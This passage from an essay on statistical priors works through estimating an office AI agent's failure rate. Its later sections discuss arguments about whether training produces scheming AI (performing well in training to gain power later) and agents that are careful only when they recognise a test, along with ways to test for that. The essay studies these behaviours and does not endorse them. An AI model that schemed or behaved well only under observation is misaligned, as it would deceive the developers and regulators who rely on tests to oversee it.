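Entropy is zero when one possibility has all the probability, and highest when all possibilities are equally probable. The rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Any other choice would be more concentrated than the facts require, so it would contain information the assessor does not have.

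Suppose that cleaning up after a serious failure of the office agent takes one, two or three hours, and that the developer knows only the average, 1.5 hours. Many distributions fit. When the only constraint is an average, the one with the highest entropy always has the same form: each extra hour multiplies the probability by a fixed factor x. The average then requires

(1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5, so 3x² + x − 1 = 0 and x ≈ 0.434.

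The probabilities of one, two and three hours are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with an entropy of 0.90. An even split between one and two hours also averages 1.5 hours, but its entropy is only 0.69, and it rules out three-hour clean-ups without any evidence.

The rule can also be justified as a strategy in a game, an interpretation that Peter Grünwald develops in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*. A forecaster announces probabilities and then receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. An opponent may choose any true distribution that averages 1.5 hours. The maximum-entropy forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.90 whatever the opponent chooses, and every other forecast has a higher worst-case expected penalty. This guarantee concerns the penalty and doesn't imply that 11.6% of clean-ups will take three hours.

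For q_u, the maximum entropy prior depends mostly on the known facts. If the record of similar agents justified an average q_u of 0.01, the rule would give a density that falls off roughly as e^(−100q). The expected number of failures in the year's 40,000 unseen sessions would be 40,000 × 0.01 = 400, which follows from the average alone, so the rule would add only the spread around that average. With no known average, the rule returns the uniform prior, but only if entropy is measured on the scale of q_u itself, because entropy for a continuous quantity is defined only relative to a base density. Kass and Wasserman remark that choosing this base is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

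The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayes' theorem. Suppose we know only that the average roll of a die is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the latest roll was odd, Bayes' theorem gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. If we instead add "the roll was odd" as a constraint and maximise entropy again, we get 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

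A defender can reply that the average of 3.5 described rolls in general, so we should drop it once we know that this roll was odd. That seems right for the die, but the assessor then needs some way, outside the rule, to decide which facts are constraints and which are data for Bayes' theorem. Treating the constraint itself as an event that we could learn would avoid this choice, but Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that this generally works only if we were already certain of the constraint.

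Seidenfeld's other objection is that the probabilities maximum entropy assigns still depend on how the possible results are described. If we also record how the spots on the visible side faces compare with the top face, a roll has 14 possible results, and giving each a probability of 1/14 no longer gives each top face 1/6. Kass and Wasserman think such problems matter little in practice, because scientists can use judgement to pick a sensible level of detail. That works for dice, but an assessor of unseen situations has much less information on which to base that judgement.

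### Jeffreys' rule

In 1946 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. The rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how well data can distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity.

For one session, let x be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it passes. The logarithm of the likelihood is x ln q + (1 − x) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is x/q − (1 − x)/(1 − q). The slope is therefore 1/q after a failure, which has probability q, and −1/(1 − q) after a pass, which has probability 1 − q. The Fisher information is the average squared slope:

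I(q) = q × 1/q² + (1 − q) × 1/(1 − q)² = 1/q + 1/(1 − q) = 1/(q(1 − q)).

Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which makes it proportional to 1/√(q(1 − q)). This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, because the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

The square root makes the rule independent of scale. If we describe q by another quantity φ, such as its logarithm, the slope is multiplied by dq/dφ and the information by (dq/dφ)². The square root of the information is therefore multiplied by dq/dφ, just as any density is when we switch from q to φ. An assessor who works with logarithms and one who works with plain rates thus get the same prior. Under it, the chance that q_u is below 0.001 is about 2%, whereas spreading probability evenly on each of four scales gave answers from 0.1% to 63%.

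This consistency does not prove that 2% is right, because other priors have the same property, as Kass and Wasserman point out. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that Jeffreys' prior is also flat on one particular scale, the arcsine of 2q − 1. Jeffreys' rule therefore still favours a scale, but it does so because equal steps on that scale are about equally easy to distinguish using data.

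Jeffreys' prior also has a practical justification. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) recounts a result by the statisticians Welch and Peers that, for a single unknown, the prior makes Bayesian and classical confidence agree closely. If many developers used it to compute 95% bounds, about 95% of the bounds would hold. The agreement is rougher for counts of failures because they can only be whole numbers.

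AI developers already use the rule. After K failures in N sessions, Jeffreys' prior becomes Beta(K + 1/2, N − K + 1/2), whose mean is

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1).

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this formula in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study that forecast how often new models would misbehave. They needed it because some types of misbehaviour never appeared in a sample, which would have made the raw forecast zero. A zero forecast makes the ratio between forecast and reality meaningless, and it gets an infinite penalty under their scoring rule if even one case occurs later. They preferred the formula to Laplace's (K + 1)/(N + 2) because it changes the raw counts less.

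When no cases are observed (K = 0), the smoothed rate depends only on the prior and the sample size. Zero cases in 100,000 conversations gives a rate of 5 in a million, and zero cases in 200,000 gives 2.5 in a million. A forecast from the smaller sample would therefore seem to be off by a factor of two when compared with a result from the larger one, even though neither sample contained a case. For one category, extremism, an older type of test had found no unsafe outputs from any of three earlier models. Williams and colleagues needed the logarithms of those three rates to fit a baseline forecast, and because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they used the smoothed rates.

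### Bernardo's reference priors

In 1979 the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed choosing the prior from which an experiment can be expected to teach the most. If the prior is π(q) and the posterior after data x is π(q | x), the information gained is

∫ π(q | x) ln[π(q | x) / π(q)] dq.

The information gain from an experiment is zero if the data change nothing and large if the posterior moves far from the prior. Before the experiment, we can average this gain over the data we might see. Bernardo's reference prior maximises the average gain in the limit where the experiment is repeated indefinitely. He needed the limit because, for an experiment of fixed size, the prior that maximises the average gain usually puts all its probability on a few isolated values.

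For a single unknown under ordinary conditions, Bernardo's method also gives Jeffreys' prior, so the two rules agree about q. They can differ when there are several unknowns. Suppose an engineer measures each of n devices twice with the same instrument and wants to know the instrument's error variance. Each device has its own true value, so there are n + 1 unknowns. Under the original form of Jeffreys' rule, the estimated variance approaches half the true variance as n grows. Bernardo's method treats the variance as the quantity of interest and the devices' true values as nuisance parameters, and its estimate approaches the true variance. Jeffreys had noticed a similar problem and recommended handling unknowns like the devices' true values separately from the rest.

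### The rules after 200,000 clean sessions

To compare the rules on the office agent, we assume for now that all 20 million future sessions will be of kinds seen in testing. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + n) after n clean sessions. The chance that a further m sessions are all clean is then approximately

(n / (n + m))^a.

Here n/(n + m) is about 1/101. With the uniform prior, a is 1, so the chance is about 1%. With Jeffreys' prior, a is 1/2, so the chance is the square root of 1/101, or about 10%.

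| Prior | Mean failure probability, per million | 95% bound, per million | Chance that the next 20 million sessions are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.0 | 15 | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 2.5 | 9.6 | 10% |
| Haldane | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 10% on exactly zero, the rest uniform | 0.0002 | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 10% on exactly one in a million, the rest uniform | 1.0 | 1 | about 1 in 2 million |

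Jaynes suggested reading a and b as imaginary observations, according to *Resolving the induction problem* (2020). The uniform prior is then equivalent to having already seen one failure and one pass, and Jeffreys' prior to having seen half of each. The real test had no failures, so the imaginary failures determine the mean. If the test had found 20 failures, the mean would have been about 105 per million with the uniform prior and 102.5 with Jeffreys' prior, so the choice between them would have mattered little. The two priors also gave similar results in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025), which monitors medical data where adverse events did occur.

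Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examined the case where no events have been observed. In their example, none of 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent has had a serious reaction. The 95% bound on the risk ranges from practically zero to 1.8%, depending on which standard "noninformative" prior a doctor picks. They conclude that such an analysis cannot count as objective. The priors are also implausible, because each gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients would react, even though the old agent harmed only about 15 in 10,000.

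An assessor might choose the uniform prior because it gives higher estimates than Jeffreys' prior and so seems safer. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that the uniform prior is one of only two common noninformative priors that reproduce the classical 3/n bound. But a higher estimate is not always more cautious, because overestimating a test's false-positive rate makes illness look less likely after a positive result. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the 3/n bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while using the average rate from a prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%.

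Haldane's prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is Beta(0, 0), which corresponds to no imaginary observations. Its density is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is flat in log-odds. Jaynes derived it from a transformation-group argument and illustrated it with a chemist trying to dissolve an unknown chemical in water. The chemical will probably dissolve every time or never, so the prior should put nearly all its weight near q = 0 and q = 1.

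Under Haldane's prior, the posterior density after n clean sessions would have to be proportional to (1 − q)^(n−1)/q. The area under this curve near zero is infinite, so it can't be scaled to a total of 1 and there is no posterior. With a single failure, the posterior would exist and its mean would equal the observed failure rate. Using a prior very close to Haldane's doesn't help, because an assessor could get almost any confidence by choosing how close to go. Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives about a 95% chance of 20 million clean sessions, and Beta(0.001, 0.001) gives 99.5%.

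### A prior probability of perfection

The 1% chance under the uniform prior is an example of an old puzzle about scientific laws. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next session is almost certain to be clean, but the chance that all of the next m sessions are clean shrinks towards zero as m grows. Applied to science, the rule implies that no amount of evidence could make an exceptionless law probable. *Resolving the induction problem* notes that every Beta prior with positive a and b has this consequence, including Jeffreys' prior.

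Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch thought this absurd, since scientists do come to believe general laws. They concluded that a law must have a nonzero probability before the evidence arrives. Jeffreys later put part of the prior on the extreme values and spread the rest evenly.

This has a dramatic effect on the office agent. If its failure probability is exactly zero, 200,000 clean sessions were certain. If the failure probability is spread uniformly, their probability was

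∫ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 200,001.

The likelihood ratio in favour of perfection is therefore n + 1. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives the same result. If an assessor gives perfection a 10% prior probability, the prior odds are one to nine, and with n = 200,000 the posterior odds are about 22,000 to one. A perfect agent is certain to complete another 20 million sessions without failure. Even a prior probability of 1 in 200,000 would rise to about 50%. One failure would reduce the probability of perfection to zero.

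An engineer might be able to defend the 10% if the payment tool rejects every account that is not on an approved list and someone has checked the code that enforces this. The engineer would then have a specific reason to think that one type of failure cannot happen, and the agent's clean record is not such a reason. Language models produce text by sampling and normally give some probability, however tiny, to almost any output, so a true zero would usually have to come from a barrier outside the model.

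The data cannot help here, because they barely distinguish a perfect agent from a very good one. An agent that fails once in a million sessions has an 82% chance of passing 200,000 in a row. If the assessor moves the 10% prior probability from a failure rate of exactly zero to a rate of exactly one in a million, that hypothesis also gets a posterior probability above 99.9%. But with the same evidence, the chance of 20 million clean sessions falls from near certainty to about one in two million.

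Jeffreys' proposal gives a probability k to each extreme. According to *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020), the posterior probability that a very long series contains no exceptions is then

(n + 1)k / ((n + 1)k + 1 − 2k).

With k = 1/4 this is (n + 1)/(n + 3). The paper calls the construction ingenious but ad hoc, and prefers a 1985 prior by Bernardo that has an information-theoretic justification and approaches certainty even faster. That kind of justification doesn't bear on whether this particular agent could be perfect, which is what a regulator would want to know.

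### Dependence on the test plan

Jeffreys' rule averages over data the test might have produced, so the prior depends on the plan for the test as well as on the agent. If the developer tests until the first failure instead of fixing the number of sessions in advance, the test lasts 1/q sessions on average, where q is the probability of failure per session. Its Fisher information is then 1/(q²(1 − q)), and Jeffreys' prior becomes proportional to 1/(q√(1 − q)).

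If the first failure comes at session 200,001, the open-ended plan gives a mean failure probability of 5.0 in a million, while a plan fixed at 200,001 sessions gives 7.5 in a million. If no failure has occurred by session 200,000, the fixed plan gives a mean of 2.5 in a million, and the open-ended plan gives no posterior, for the same reason that Haldane's prior gives none.

Many Bayesians find it unacceptable for Jeffreys' prior to depend on the rule for when to stop testing. Under the likelihood principle, two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions, and the developer's intentions about when to stop have no effect on the agent. The statistician Seymour Geisser rejected Jeffreys' prior for this reason and preferred the uniform one. Kass and Wasserman add that the posterior can also depend on the order in which someone processes two batches of data.

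One reply is that the choice of a test plan may itself carry information. For example, a developer who plans to test until the first failure presumably expects one. Another reply is to give up the likelihood principle to get reliable error rates. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) compared the two priors in a case with 2 failures in 40 trials, and found that the bounds' error rates matched the stated rates much better when each plan used its own prior. The paper also proposes computing one prior from both batches together, which removes the dependence on order. These replies are reasonable if a prior is meant to produce bounds with reliable error rates, but they don't help someone who wanted the prior to express what we know about the agent.

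### Dependence on the question

Suppose the developer distinguishes three types of serious failure: wrong payments, leaked files and deleted archives. If the assessor applies Jeffreys' rule to all the outcomes of a session together, the mean rate after the clean test is 2.5 in a million for each type of failure and 7.5 in a million for failures of any type. If the assessor applies the rule to the overall failure rate alone, the mean for failures of any type is 2.5 in a million. The uniform prior has the same problem, with overall means of 15 and 5 in a million respectively.

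Bernardo's method requires the assessor to name the quantity of interest first, so the overall rate doesn't grow each time someone adds a type of failure to the list. But if a privacy officer asks only about leaks, the method puts the rate of leaks at 2.5 in a million, and if a manager asks about all failures, it puts their total rate at 2.5 in a million too. The two numbers can't both express one person's beliefs unless that person thinks leaks are the only failures that happen. Clarke and Wasserman study this conflict in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters* and look for a compromise between priors that are noninformative about one quantity and priors that are noninformative about all of them.

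Followers of Bernardo can answer that a reference prior is meant as a neutral starting point for a single question, not as an expression of anyone's beliefs. That answer is coherent, but a safety case has to combine many questions, and its numbers should be consistent with one another. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) also found that reference priors of this type perform badly when some categories have no observations, as is normal for serious failures, and argued for returning to the uniform prior.

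### Improper priors

Haldane's prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. Formal rules often produce such priors for quantities without an upper limit. The posterior may still be proper, but this isn't guaranteed. Kass and Wasserman give an example in which an analyst wants to estimate how much the averages of several groups vary, and the obvious prior for that variation leads to an improper posterior. An assessor who compares failure rates across several products could have the same problem.

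Software may not reveal that a posterior is improper. Bernardo (1997) mentions analysts who got "nice pictures of posterior distributions that do not exist". He thinks the first requirement for any formal rule should be that it gives a proper posterior for every sample of the minimum size.

Even a proper posterior can be paradoxical. The statistician Mervyn Stone imagined rolling a four-sided die marked a, a⁻¹, b and b⁻¹ many times and writing down the results, where a letter and its inverse cancel if they are adjacent. Someone then rolls once more and shows us only the new string. For any original string, the last roll had a 1/4 chance of cancelling a letter. But the string we see could have come from four originals, and in three of them the last roll cancelled a letter. A flat prior over all strings treats the four as equally probable, so it puts the chance of a cancellation at 3/4.

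A common response to the problems with improper priors is to use a very spread-out proper prior. Kass and Wasserman warn that this often only hides the problem, because the conclusion depends on how spread out the prior is, as it did with the two near-copies of Haldane's prior. *Reference Analysis* also warns that flat proper priors often conceal important assumptions. This objection does not apply to Jeffreys' prior for a single failure probability when the number of sessions is fixed, because that prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), is proper.

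### Priors as conventions

Jeffreys changed his mind about what his rules could achieve. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability given a set of data, and that anyone who assigns another is "simply wrong". By 1955 he accepted that there might be many equally good methods, and suggested choosing between them by international agreement, as scientists do with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman report that most statisticians have moved the same way and now treat a prior set by a formal rule much like the default setting in a computer program.

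Much of the criticism doesn't apply if the rules are treated as conventions. A developer and a regulator who agree on Jeffreys' prior in advance can compare products on equal terms, and neither can adjust the prior after seeing the results. But the choice of prior, unlike the choice of units, affects predictions. Replacing the uniform prior with Jeffreys' raises the estimated chance of a clean year from 1% to 10%.

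Kass and Wasserman conclude that default priors are reasonable when the data dominate the prior, and that Jeffreys' rule is then the best of them. When the sample is small for the number of unknowns, they consider trusting any default dangerous. Even a test of 200,000 sessions, if it records no failures, leaves the estimate heavily dependent on the choice of prior. They suggest running two default priors and checking whether the results agree, though they admit that the only fully reliable check is to work out a prior from real knowledge and see what changes.

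For unseen kinds of situation, there are no data to outweigh the prior. Jeffreys' prior has a mean of 1/2, so it predicts the same 20,000 serious failures as the uniform prior. If the developer could randomly sample 1,000 sessions of these kinds and all had no serious failures, the prediction would fall to about 40 under the uniform prior and 20 under Jeffreys'. The sample would reduce the estimate by a factor of at least 500, while the choice between the two rules would then change it by a factor of two.

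## Counting and simplicity arguments about AI behaviour

Some AI safety researchers start from the training process that produced the office agent's behaviour, which formal rules for setting a prior leave out. They consider all the behaviours that training could have produced and estimate how likely it is to have produced one that stays safe in situations the training data did not cover. They either count the possible behaviours or weight them by simplicity.

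### The counting argument

A counting argument about AI behaviour has four steps:

1. Many goals, or many ways of generalising, would lead a system to do well on its training data.
2. Few of them would also lead it to behave safely in new situations.
3. We have no good reason to think that training favours those few.
4. The system will therefore probably behave unsafely in some new situations.

The best-known of these arguments is about scheming, the term Carlsmith (2023) uses in *Scheming AIs* for an AI system performing well in training in order to gain power later. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps meant to improve its score.

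Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during a training episode. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as collecting coins, collecting something that nearly always accompanies coins, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because a high score now may help it pursue any of these later. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers score well, so we should expect training to select a schemer, other things equal.

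Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because it assumes that training is about equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model. Training might instead favour a whole class of models. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where a man ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Ignoring other cuisines, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is equally likely.

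Counting goals also leaves out how strongly training selects among them. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Carlsmith gives a toy case with 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps can offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. This only helps if training selects against schemers, and the counting argument concerns schemers that already score well. Carlsmith thinks training might still select against them, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to act, which could lower its score.

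Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this argument is informal, and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training.

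### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about overfitting. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples without learning a pattern that holds for new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can give almost any answers outside the training set. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to select one that overfits.

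They illustrate the argument with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning answers to pairs. Among those that fit all 992 examples, the fraction that get at least half of the other pairs right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network still generalised to new sums.

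Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks generalise even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new inputs. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples, the networks achieved near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new inputs. Ordinary training from similar settings reached 98.5% on new inputs, so gradient descent did not settle on the bad solutions available nearby.

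Belrose and Pope conclude that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference. They also reject the hazy version because many researchers once had the same hazy expectation about overfitting. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's figure is 250 times higher, but it applies only to systems that already have goals and understand their situation.

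The parallel with overfitting clearly defeats the strict argument but weakens the hazy one less. Someone who knew nothing about how networks generalise could reasonably have given overfitting a substantial probability. Learning that networks rarely overfit should then lower the probability of scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against scheming. Similarly, if we learn that Bob prefers golf to the cinema, although his town has more cinemas than golf courses, we still know little about where he eats. A schemer also does not overfit in the ordinary sense, because it could pursue the same goal during training and afterwards.

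Belrose and Pope consider a reason to spread probability evenly over an AI system's goals but not over its behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer allows the principle of indifference only for variables that explain the others, so his rule would support this distinction if goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject the rule and add that goals are only a convenient summary of patterns in behaviour. Their second claim is less convincing for systems that plan explicitly, because such a system's goal can explain its actions in the same way that a person's goal of visiting New York explains why they bought a ticket.

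### What to count

There is no single way to spread probability evenly over AI systems, just as there is none for the chords in Bertrand's paradox. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a reward. Training then sets billions of parameters, and people describe the resulting system in terms of goals. A distribution that is even over parameters can be very uneven over goals, so an assessor who counts goals and treats each as equally likely is making a substantial assumption about training.

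Some defenders of counting agree that functions are the wrong thing to count. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent once we count programs, because a simple specification leaves more bits free. Suppose a network's parameters act as a program of 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 200 bits, the other 800 are free, so 2^800 programs contain the rule. If memorising the training examples takes 900 bits, only 2^100 programs do that, whatever answers they give on other inputs. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalise, while counting functions predicts that it will overfit.

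This answers the overfitting objection, but the argument for danger now depends on how many bits it takes to specify safe and unsafe goals. Another defender replied in the same discussion that this makes little difference, because goals that match human values get a small share under any measure that seems reasonable. An opponent asked why this reasoning doesn't also rule out what deep learning already does well. Language models follow instructions in languages that the instruction training barely covered, although countless other ways of generalising would have fitted the same data.

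The defender's claim has some force, because we would probably have to put specific information about human values into the measure to make safe goals common in advance. But "nearly every reasonable measure" is itself a count of measures and needs its own justification. A small share before training also does not imply a small share afterwards. Most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times because they are useful. To get from the size of a set to a probability, we need to know how the selection process works, and people disagree about how it works for safe behaviour in unseen situations.

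### Solomonoff's prior

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a precise form of weighting by simplicity in the 1960s. In his scheme, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, reads random bits as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits has a probability of 2^(−ℓ). The prior probability of some data is the total probability of all programs whose output begins with those data.

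Short programs contribute most of this total. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, so a hypothesis that predicts exactly x gets a weight of roughly 2^(−K(x)), which halves with each extra bit of program length. Nobody can compute K(x) in general, but researchers can approximate it by compressing x.

Program length depends on the language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

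K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The proof uses a program of c bits that makes U simulate V. Putting it in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program that runs on U and outputs x. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x.

People often ignore the constant, which is reasonable when evidence distinguishes the hypotheses. If each of 200,000 sessions favours the true hypothesis by an average of 0.01 bits, they total 2,000 bits, which outweighs a head start of 1,000 bits. If the likelihood ratio is 1 in every session, the sessions contribute nothing and the head start remains. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear when these constants matter in arguments about scheming.

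The choice of programming language affects the estimate for the office agent. After the clean tests, two hypotheses remained. Either the agent is careful everywhere (q_u = 0.001), or it is careful only on the kinds of task in the test set (q_u = 0.5). The second hypothesis needs an exception for unfamiliar tasks, so it should be the longer program. If the exception takes three extra bits, the prior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of general carefulness, and the expected number of serious failures in the year's 40,000 unseen sessions is about 2,260. If it takes ten extra bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the expected number is about 60. A language with a built-in term for "familiar task" could give the three-bit figure, and a language without one could give the ten-bit figure. No session of a tested kind would be evidence for either figure.

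Carlsmith avoids the choice of machine by counting the parameters that a network would need. Schemers can have almost any goal, so training could give them a very simple one, but Carlsmith doubts that this would save many parameters. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Any capable model needs those concepts anyway to understand its surroundings, so using one as a goal may add very few parameters. For the same reason, the exception in the office agent's second hypothesis might add few parameters if the underlying model already distinguishes familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones.

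Belrose and Pope attack simplicity arguments with another parody, in which training should favour an overfitting network that gives the same answer to every new input, because doing so is very simple. This parody is weaker than their first, because the network would still have to fit the training examples and then switch to the constant answer, and that combination need not be simpler than one rule that covers everything. Their objection to the word "simple" is stronger. If it only means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions", calling a hypothesis simple just repeats that it is likely.

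### What trained networks favour

Researchers can avoid that circularity by measuring simplicity separately from probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this for small networks that give a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible sets of answers, each a different function. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers.

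Each function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, but the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. With ordinary random settings, these two effects nearly cancelled, so simple and complex functions had roughly equal total probability.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. They compared the networks with a learner that picks at random from the roughly 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training data. The random learner did no better than chance, as Wolpert's theorem implies. The trained networks did well when the true function was simple and badly when it was very complex.

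To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, they weakened it by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. The networks then generalised much worse on simple targets. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

The initial distribution acts as a Bayesian prior. All functions that fit the training data perfectly have a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Predictions from this prior matched the main trends in the functions that gradient descent found. For these networks, an assessor could therefore obtain a prior by experiment instead of choosing one by argument.

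That is still far from possible for the office agent. Nobody can list the functions a large language model might compute, or expect to find a useful one by setting its parameters at random. The result also depends on the initial settings, so an assessor cannot simply transfer it from one system to another. We have no compression measure that can show whether "careful everywhere" is simpler for a particular model than "careful only on familiar tasks".

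A preference for simplicity need not favour safety either. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks with ordinary settings, the function they found most often was typically simpler than the true one. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described a similar problem in a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right. When they moved the coin in a few per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to collect it. This is encouraging, because from the counting argument we would have expected the agent to learn some stranger rule that also fitted the new episodes. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, whereas the developer of the office agent doesn't know what to vary to cover kinds of situation that nobody has thought of.

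### "Non-canonical" probabilities

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) uses the invariance theorem to argue that no single estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe can have scientific authority. A probability is canonical, in the essay's sense, if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because observations of orbits move everyone's estimates towards the same narrow range.

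For AI, the essay imagines two ideal reasoners whose frameworks work like different programming languages. One framework resembles AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of advanced AI to an approaching asteroid, and makes catastrophe through misaligned goals easy to describe. The other resembles philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and makes a stable outcome easy to describe. Both frameworks fit the history of AI so far, so another year without catastrophe has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between them.

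Let h be the average probability of catastrophe among the high-risk accounts and l the average among the low-risk ones. Suppose the high-risk accounts are d bits shorter in one framework and d bits longer in the other. If there are no other accounts and the evidence is neutral, the two overall estimates differ by

(h − l) × (2^d − 1) / (2^d + 1).

With h = 90%, l = 1% and d = 5, one reasoner estimates the risk at about 87% and the other at about 4%.

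New evidence might increase the disagreement between two reasoners. Suppose a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws. One reasoner might raise their estimate of the risk because they think AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them. The other might lower theirs because they expect the discovery to lead governments to act.

The mathematics is sound for the simple case, but it describes real disputes only if its assumptions hold. Moderate accounts would bring h and l closer together, which would shrink the gap. The invariance theorem gives an upper limit on how far two frameworks can disagree, but it doesn't show that they reach that limit, and nobody has measured d for anyone's actual views. The claim that current evidence is neutral is also debatable, because people on both sides appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and institutions, and some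 of those facts could favour one side.

The essay's second argument is about the definition of existential catastrophe, which some people take to be the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A program that classifies simulated futures has to stop after a finite time, and humanity might recover later, so every such program misclassifies some futures. This problem does not affect the office agent, because a payment to the wrong account happens within one session and people can check it.

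### Known and disputed mechanisms

Suppose astronomers on a planet that no meteor has ever hit see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. It would be absurd for them to call the chance of extinction unknowable, because they have tested the laws of motion on other bodies and can apply them to the meteor.

The case shows that a lack of precedent does not by itself make a probability arbitrary. This is consistent with the essay, whose own example of a canonical probability is an asteroid impact that nobody has observed. The asteroid differs from the AI cases because everyone agrees on the mechanism. Astronomers may disagree about its speed or mass, but they know which measurements would resolve the disagreement. With advanced AI, people disagree about what determines the outcome, so they may also disagree about what a given observation means.

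For some unseen situations, knowledge of the software can justify a prior without a count of possible behaviours. Suppose an office agent's software silently drops everything after the first 100,000 words of a document, and no test has used a document that long. An engineer can predict that the agent will miss instructions near the end of such a document. Likewise, if the agent's payment tool enforces a list of approved accounts, payments to unlisted accounts will fail even in situations that nobody has tested.

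Even when a mechanism is known, the engineer may have described it incorrectly. Suppose the calculation gives a 1 in a billion chance per session of a payment to an unlisted account. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the check has a gap, and such payments would then occur once in 100 sessions, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000 per session. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the engineer's description is wrong.

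A dispute of the other type is over whether the agent is careful only when it recognises a test. The developer may think training produced a general habit of care, while a regulator thinks it produced a habit of passing tests. The essay's remedy is for the two sides to find an observable early sign and agree, before anyone looks for it, which way it should move their estimates.

For example, the developer and the regulator could agree to run sessions that contain no clue that they are tests. If the regulator's hypothesis implies a failure in half of such sessions, ten sessions without a failure have a probability of about 0.001 under that hypothesis. They have a probability of 0.99 under the developer's hypothesis, which implies a failure probability of 0.001 per session. This result would raise the odds in favour of general care from six to one to about 6,000 to one, whereas 200,000 ordinary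 sessions had left them unchanged. The two sides must first agree that the clues are gone, because a regulator who thinks the agent can still recognise the sessions as tests has no reason to update on the result.

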